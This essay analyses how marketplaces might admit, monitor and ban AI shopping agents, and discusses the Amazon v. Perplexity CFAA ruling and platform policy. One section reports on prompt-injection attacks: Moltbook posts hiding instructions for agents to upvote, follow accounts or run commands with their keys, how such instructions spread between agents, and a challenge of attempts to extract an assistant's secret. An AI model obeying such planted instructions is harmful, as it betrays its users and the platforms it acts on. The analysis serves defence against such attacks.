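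Honest agents will sometimes fail too. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a game player whose lost connection looks like bad sportsmanship. They also explain why a community can't simply excuse mistakes, since cheats would then claim to have made one. Moving an agent down one level after a first minor failure is a reasonable compromise, because it penalizes the agent but lets it recover.

### Why entry checks expire

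The evidence behind each level describes the agent at one point in time. Afterwards, the principal may withdraw the agent's authority, the operator may replace the model, or someone may steal the agent's credentials. SecurityWeek reported that Moltbook's exposed database contained 1.5 million authentication tokens and that outsiders could edit it. Before the developer fixed the flaw, an attacker could have taken over an agent with a perfect record.

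An agent can also become harmful because of something it reads. In *Risk Assessment Report*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) counted 506 attempts to plant instructions among 19,802 Moltbook posts (2.6%) from about 72 hours in January 2026. One account published 60 posts, nearly all identical, with hidden instructions for agents to upvote the post and follow certain accounts. Another account posted comments urging agents to run a command using their own access keys.

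Such instructions can spread because one agent's output becomes another's input, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains. In the marketplace, a product description could tell each agent that reads it to copy the instruction into a review. If 50 agents read each review and 1% of them obey, each affected agent will affect an average of 0.5 others, and the spread will die out. If 4% obey, each will affect an average of two others, and the number of new cases will double at every step. The marketplace can reduce the number of readers by not letting agents on trial post reviews, and can use a circuit breaker to stop reviews when many contain the same text.

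Riegler and Gautam didn't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions in the 506 posts. Later studies produced higher figures but used different definitions. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found such instructions in about 10% of 137,014 items. *When Agents Talk* classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category. Together the studies are good evidence that hostile text was common on a platform with few controls, but they don't show how often it worked.

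A well-protected agent can be hard to manipulate. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands from emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded.

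Even so, 6,000 failed attempts are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,000, assuming they were independent. At that rate, a hostile listing read by 100,000 equally resistant agents could compromise about 50 of them. The marketplace will also receive agents with weaker models and no such rules.

Each check needs its own expiry date. The marketplace could verify the operator's signature on every request, the agent's authority before every order, and the principal's legal identity once a year. It could request a new attestation whenever the operator changes the software. None of these checks would reveal that an agent had obeyed a hidden instruction, so the marketplace also has to monitor what agents do.

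### Cloudflare's conduct checks

Cloudflare is developing a way to monitor bots that it has already approved. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published on 16 October, announced a system that tracks two kinds of behaviour:

- Whether the bot obeys *robots.txt*, a file in which a website lists the pages that bots should not fetch.
- What the bot does when a site returns the code 429, "Too Many Requests". It might slow down, pause or continue at the same rate.

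The system uses these observations to place each bot in a *trust band*, a range that shows how consistently the bot respects sites' preferences. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the system is already running inside Cloudflare. The company plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public data service, and later to let customers choose the band below which they treat a bot differently. It has not set a date, and *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (AiSeek, 2026) notes that the company has not said what would happen to a bot at each threshold.

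The trust bands would allow a more gradual response than removal from the verified list. Cloudflare removed Perplexity's bot from that list in 2025, after it tried to reach content on sites that had opted out and then tried to get around their blocks. With them, customers could restrict a bot as soon as its behaviour began to deteriorate.

The two signals were chosen for crawlers, however, and are much less informative about buyers. A fraudster's agent that places one order and makes no other requests would break neither rule. Operators also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to user-directed agents. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not apply to theirs, while Anthropic says all its bots respect it. A low band could therefore reflect a difference in policy. PPC Land also warns that a newer agent with few recorded violations may simply be obscure.

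For purchasing agents, the marketplace would need different signals, such as the share of orders that end in a dispute, attempts to exceed a spending limit, and sudden changes of delivery address. It could still adopt the 429 check, which is simple and hard for an operator to call unfair.

### Whom to remove

The marketplace should remove the party that caused the harm, and the pattern of failures often shows who that is. Suppose three of Shopper's 1,000 customers make false claims about their orders. Banning those three solves the problem without affecting the other 997. But if 300 customers' agents start ordering the wrong cartridges on the day Shopper releases an update, the update is probably at fault, and the marketplace should suspend that version until Shopper fixes it.

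If an agent suddenly changes its delivery address after months of normal orders, someone may have hijacked it. The marketplace should suspend that instance, cancel its credentials and contact the accounting firm that uses it, but should not ban the firm, which may be the victim. Banning the operator, Shopper, makes sense if it ignores complaints or disguises its agents to get past a block.

Cloudflare's bot directory can help with this choice because it labels a bot "direct" if its operator controls it and "intermediary" if end users can control it. Misconduct by a direct bot is usually the operator's responsibility, while misconduct by an intermediary may come from a single user.

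When the marketplace can't identify the principal, it has to ban whatever the offender would find hardest to replace, such as a payment method or an operator's domain. IP addresses are a poor choice because many people may share one, and Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out that some of them don't know their connection passes through a shared server.

The same post describes a way to limit whitewashing without identifying anyone. A customer would carry an anonymous credential showing a good history with the marketplace. A banned customer could come back but, with no good history to show, would start at the bottom of the ladder. Like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, this makes a good record valuable, so the marketplace doesn't have to trace every customer who has misbehaved.

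### Notice, appeals and wrongful bans

Limits also give the marketplace time to investigate before it bans anyone. Suppose an honest customer would bring in $72 over the next three years, at $2 a month. If a harmful one could take $500, the marketplace does better by banning a suspect once the probability of harm exceeds 72/(72 + 500), or about 13%. If limits reduce the possible loss to $20, the threshold rises to 72/(72 + 20), or about 78%. An agent on trial with a 30% chance of being harmful should therefore keep its limited access while the marketplace investigates, but an equally suspect agent that could take $500 should lose most of its powers at once.

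This calculation leaves out the harm to the customer. A wrongly banned accounting firm may lose its order history and any credit it had, and may have to find another supplier quickly. If other platforms copy the ban, one mistake could shut the firm out of several markets.

Bans can also result from other people's actions. During Irarrázaval's challenge, Google suspended an account because it received too many emails. A competitor could get the toner agent suspended under a similar rule by flooding it with messages. The marketplace should judge an agent by what it sends and does, and treat a flood of incoming messages as a possible attack on the agent.

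A notice of suspension should go to the principal as well as the operator, since the accounting firm may not know what its agent did. It should name the rule and the orders involved, list the powers the agent has lost and for how long, and explain how to appeal. The marketplace has a legitimate reason not to describe its detection methods, since fraudsters would use the description to evade them, but the firm can't contest an accusation without knowing which transactions are in question. The notice should also explain what will happen to orders already in progress, so that a ban doesn't leave a seller unpaid or a buyer without goods.

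If a threat is urgent, the marketplace can suspend an agent first and hear the appeal afterwards. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review it, with access to the agent's logs and the firm's delegation credential. The review needs a deadline, because a firm that needs toner can't wait three months for a decision. Honest customers depend on appeals more than fraudsters do, because a fraudster may find it easier to open a new account. If the firm wins, the marketplace should restore the firm's previous level and record so that it doesn't have to start again as a newcomer.

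## Whether a platform may refuse a user's agent

A marketplace may want to exclude an agent that has broken no rule except a ban on agents. Suppose the accounting firm has been a customer for years, and Shopper's agent logs in with the firm's permission and pays in advance. The marketplace then announces that customers may no longer use outside agents. The firm could object with the *tool argument*:

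1. The customer may enter the marketplace and buy things there.
2. The agent is the customer's tool, like a browser.
3. A customer who may enter may also choose which tool to use.
4. The agent may therefore enter.

The marketplace could reply with the *owner argument*:

1. The platform owns the service and pays to run it.
2. It bears much of the risk when something goes wrong.
3. Whoever owns a service and bears its risks may set the terms of entry, including which tools customers use.
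4. The platform may therefore refuse the agent.

Both arguments are weakest at their third premise. Permission to enter doesn't always include permission to use any tool, since a library can admit a reader but forbid cameras. Software can also greatly increase what a customer can do. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands the facts, ticket brokers used RMG's software to grab scarce tickets. Anyone may buy a ticket, but a broker with such software can take many that would otherwise go to people clicking by hand.

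Taken literally, the owner argument would let a platform forbid almost any software. *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists ad blockers, price trackers, translation tools and screen readers among the tools that platforms might then control. A screen reader doesn't make fraud more likely, so the platform's risks can't justify banning it.

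### How Comet shops on Amazon

The lawsuit *Amazon v. Perplexity* has tested parts of both arguments. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describe how it works:

1. A user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
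2. Comet, which runs on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

All of Amazon's traffic therefore comes from the user's computer, although Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant's steps.

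Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents.

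Perplexity replied that Amazon did not believe in its customers' "right to hire labor", as Customer Experience Dive reports. Comparing an agent to a hired worker helps Perplexity less than comparing it to a browser. A shop can ask a customer's assistant to say who sent them and can turn away an assistant who has caused trouble, but it can't easily object to a customer's glasses, which are more like a browser.

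### The March injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

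She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a service that combined people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users had given it access to their accounts, but Facebook had told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it. This holding is close to the owner argument, because the customer's consent doesn't replace the platform's.

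The injunction never took effect, because court orders suspended it during Perplexity's appeal, as Ballard Spahr (2026) explains.

### The ruling of 4 August

Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel decided the appeal on the question of who had accessed Amazon's computers.

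At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. In the panel's opinion of 4 August 2026, Judge Milan Smith wrote instead that, with the Assistant's help, it is "the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". He explained that the CFAA applies to persons and that, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

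The panel rejected the remaining possibility, that Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), under which access means entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers had not communicated with Amazon's. The panel therefore held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA or the California law, and it cancelled the injunction.

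The panel didn't overrule *Power Ventures*. It noted that the court in that case had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had spent most of its analysis on whether Power had permission. Cooley explains that Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. A company whose servers contact a platform directly may therefore still need the platform's permission.

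The panel was also concerned about users. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping it. The panel doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser, and courts interpret real ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the panel either. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges found the alleged damage to the shopping experience abstract, because users who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant for poor results. They also found the evidence of cybersecurity risk limited. In their view, blocking the Assistant would leave shoppers with less choice and hold back a new technology without good reason.

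The ruling supports the second premise of the tool argument, but only for these two laws and for software that works like Comet. The panel didn't decide whether customers may use any tool they like, and it wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

### Amazon's next steps

Yona (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case could continue in the district court.

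Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The panel's answer on access depended on its understanding of how Comet works, so Amazon could reopen the question if it can show that this understanding was wrong.

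The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse agent. Users saw a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that Muse kept passwords and payment methods in secure storage, where the agent couldn't see them. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

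Amazon had a practical reason to block Muse as well as sue Perplexity, since a block works immediately and doesn't need a judge's approval. About three weeks later, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests. Signing all of them would resolve the complaint about identification, but not the one about credentials.

### Questions the ruling leaves open

The panel noted that Amazon could still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". In an earlier dispute, *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from LinkedIn wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA. But the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, Ropes & Gray reports.

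Contract terms bind only those who accept them. The accounting firm accepted the marketplace's terms when it opened its account, but Shopper may never have accepted them. The marketplace could close the firm's account for using a banned agent. To sue Shopper, the marketplace might have to argue that Shopper wrongly induced customers to break their contracts or interfered with the marketplace's servers. Wilson Sonsini notes that the panel left such claims open.

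Closing customers' accounts is simpler, but the platform loses sales. Wu (2026) observes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who use agents against its rules, but that nothing in the court record suggests it had closed the account of any user of the Assistant.

It is also unclear whether an operator may get around a technical block. The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the Assistant, so Amazon may try to block it. Similarly, if the marketplace blocks Shopper's software, Shopper might disguise it. Wu argues that such a block differs from a password check because the customer's password is still valid and the platform objects only to the software. On this view, the block is a contract term written in code, and getting around it isn't hacking. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether breaching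 limits of this kind makes access unauthorized.

A 2018 Ninth Circuit decision, *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, gives some support to Wu's view. Rimini used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for Oracle's customers, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The court held that this didn't violate California's computer law, because the customers were generally entitled to the files. The marketplace could still argue that a product page is different from a checkout, where an agent spends money.

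The ruling gives less protection to agents that run on their operator's servers. The toner agent runs on Shopper's servers, which communicate directly with the marketplace, much as Power's did with Facebook. Muse also works from a cloud machine. Cooley expects that direct contact with a platform's servers, or greater control by the AI company, could lead to a different result.

Wu objects that where the software runs is a poor test, since an agent may do the same task from either place. He would ask who the task is for. If the toner agent looks up prices to buy cartridges for the accounting firm, Shopper would be presumed to share the firm's right to enter. Shopper would lose that presumption if it used the firm's login to copy the whole catalogue for its own database.

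This is a better guide to who is responsible, but it is hard to apply at admission because the marketplace never sees what the firm asked for. Wu replies that platforms can examine the requests that reach their servers and get the rest of the evidence in court. That may be enough for a lawsuit over a copied catalogue, but it won't help the marketplace decide whether to admit an agent that has just arrived.

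Operators have a legal reason to move their agents into customers' browsers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their systems and other companies' websites. Agents in a customer's browser are the hardest for platforms to recognise, so the ruling may make it harder for marketplaces to tell agents from people.

The panel also didn't decide whether an agent has to identify itself. If a marketplace uses identification only to refuse agents, honest operators lose customers they could have kept by disguising their agents. A marketplace that wants to know which visitors are agents therefore has to offer something in return, such as faster access or higher spending limits.

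The ruling was a preliminary assessment of Amazon's chances of winning. Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow it, and other countries apply their own computer-misuse laws.

### What platforms' terms allow

Platforms have taken quite different approaches to agents in 2026:

| Platform or scheme | Position on agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, for shoppers | Agents need Amazon's authorisation, and customers who break the rules can lose their accounts |
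| Amazon, for sellers | Sellers' agents must identify themselves |
| Shopify's Agentic Storefronts | Agents can find products and check out through Shopify's own systems |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Shops can sell through agents and remain the merchant of record |

Amazon's rules for sellers' agents make identification a condition of access, but under its rules for shoppers' agents, an agent can identify itself and still be blocked. One possible reason is that sellers' agents help stock the store, whereas shoppers' agents come between Amazon and its customers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

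Amazon opposes only some shopping agents. Its own "Buy for Me" feature buys products from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. In October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was "having conversations" with possible outside partners, according to PPC Land. But that August, Amazon had changed its robots.txt file to keep out bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

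Amazon defends its position by comparing agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says respect the wishes of restaurants and airlines that don't want to take part. The comparison fits a company that takes orders and passes them on, but it fits less well when the customer already has an account with the seller and only wants help using it.

### The case for letting platforms decide

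The marketplace usually knows its own risks best and pays for many of its mistakes. If a regulator forced it to admit an agent that turned out to be fraudulent, the marketplace and its sellers would lose money. They might also have to deal with angry customers whose agents had bought the wrong things.

Even honest agents can be expensive to serve. Suppose a person looks at 20 pages before buying toner, while an agent compares 500. If each page costs the marketplace 0.05 cents, the agent's visit costs 25 cents. The marketplace can afford that if it earns $2 per order and every visit ends in one. But if only one visit in ten does, it spends $2.50 on visits for each order and loses 50 cents.

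This is a good reason to limit agents but a poor reason to ban them, because a maximum of 100 pages per visit would reduce the cost to 50 cents per order and still let honest agents compare plenty of cartridges. The marketplace could likewise limit fraud by requiring prepayment and a delegation credential. A ban is easier to justify when no limit would work, for example if an agent stores customers' passwords insecurely and its operator refuses to fix the problem.

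Platforms also worry about becoming dependent on the companies that make agents. If half of the marketplace's orders came through Shopper, Shopper's maker could demand a commission and send customers elsewhere if the marketplace refused. Meta, Google and OpenAI are large enough to do this to many retailers, so a right of entry for every agent might strengthen one group of powerful companies at the expense of another.

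### The competition objection

According to Courthouse News, Perplexity argued in court that Amazon's real motive was that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to eliminate a competitor to its own AI tools. These claims serve Perplexity's interests, but a simple calculation shows why a large platform might refuse even harmless agents.

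The admission formula assumes that a marketplace earns nothing when it refuses an agent. This is roughly right for a small marketplace, whose customers will probably go elsewhere. A dominant marketplace's customers are more likely to place the order themselves. Suppose an order from an honest agent earns the marketplace $2, and the same order placed by the customer earns $3 because the customer also sees advertisements. If 90% of customers place the order themselves after their agents are refused, the marketplace earns an average of $2.70 per refused order. It would therefore earn more by refusing every agent than by admitting them, even if none were harmful.

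With these figures, a platform gains by refusing an agent whenever more than two thirds of customers return. A platform's judgement about agents is therefore least reliable where customers have the fewest alternatives. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, expects the lawsuit to help determine whether dominant platforms may police entry to the market for agents.

Platforms can reply that customers have other places to shop, which is a good answer for toner, which many shops sell, but a weaker one for a product sold on only one site. Having other places to shop also doesn't help the makers of new agents, because few people will pay for a shopping agent that can't use the largest store, even if it works everywhere else.

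A broad computer-access law would make this problem worse because ignoring a platform's objection could lead to prosecution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that a company could then make research criminal just by sending a letter. Its example is a researcher who creates accounts listing different races or genders to see whether a service shows them different housing offers.

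### When a few companies keep the lists

A company that screens visitors for thousands of websites could shut an agent out of most of them at once, whereas an agent refused by one marketplace can still turn to others. Cloudflare could gain this kind of power through its list of verified bots, and the card networks could gain it through their lists of approved agents.

Small websites have good reason to use a list like Cloudflare's, because they can't examine every operator themselves. But Cloudflare could harm operators without refusing any of them. If its default setting challenges agents that aren't on its list, most sites may never change it, and an operator with ten customers could face extra checks almost everywhere without any website choosing to impose them.

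Open methods such as Web Bot Auth reduce this power somewhat, but a marketplace that uses them still has to decide how to treat operators it doesn't know, which the lists are meant to do for it.

### Possible remedies

A platform could publish its criteria for admitting agents. The marketplace might announce that agents must sign their requests, show a valid grant, stay below 100 pages per visit and pay in advance on their first five orders. Shopper could check beforehand whether its agent met these conditions, and outsiders could see whether the marketplace applied them.

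Publishing admission criteria doesn't make them fair. A marketplace could require every agent to show its user all sponsored results, which would protect the marketplace's advertising but do nothing against fraud. Platforms should therefore state the harm each rule is meant to prevent, so that a reviewer can ask whether a milder rule would be enough.

Equal treatment would address this more directly. If 0.3% of the orders placed by the marketplace's own agent end in an upheld complaint, an outside agent with the same rate should get the same limits. The marketplace could still start newcomers on lower limits. An auditor would need both agents' complaint records and would have to check that the agents were doing similar work.

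A platform that sends agents to other sites should follow the rules it sets for agents that visit its own. Amazon asks outside agents to operate openly and respect a service's decision not to take part, so its own agent, "Buy for Me", should identify itself to other retailers and stay away from those that object.

An independent registry, one that neither sells bot protection nor runs a shop, could confirm who runs an agent and whether it has met an agreed standard. This could reduce the need for operators to persuade every platform separately. But the registry wouldn't pay for fraud by the agents it approved, so it shouldn't be able to force a platform to give them credit. A sensible compromise is to require large platforms to give reasons when they refuse a registered agent. Several competing registries would be safer than one, because a single registry could become a gatekeeper itself.

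An internal appeal helps when the platform has made a factual mistake, such as blaming Shopper for another operator's traffic. It does little against a deliberate policy. Meta knows why Amazon blocked Muse, and another Amazon employee is unlikely to reverse the decision. Such cases need a court, a competition authority or an independent panel with power over the platform.

Lawmakers could impose these duties only on platforms with few substitutes. A small marketplace that refuses Shopper's agents mostly harms itself, while a dominant one can harm customers and rival agents without losing much. In 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, which would create a federal framework for consumer agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

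The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires very large platforms to let users pass their data to a third party they have authorised. An agent might use this right to obtain someone's order history, which would help it choose the right printer toner, for example, but the requirement doesn't expressly allow the agent to place an order.
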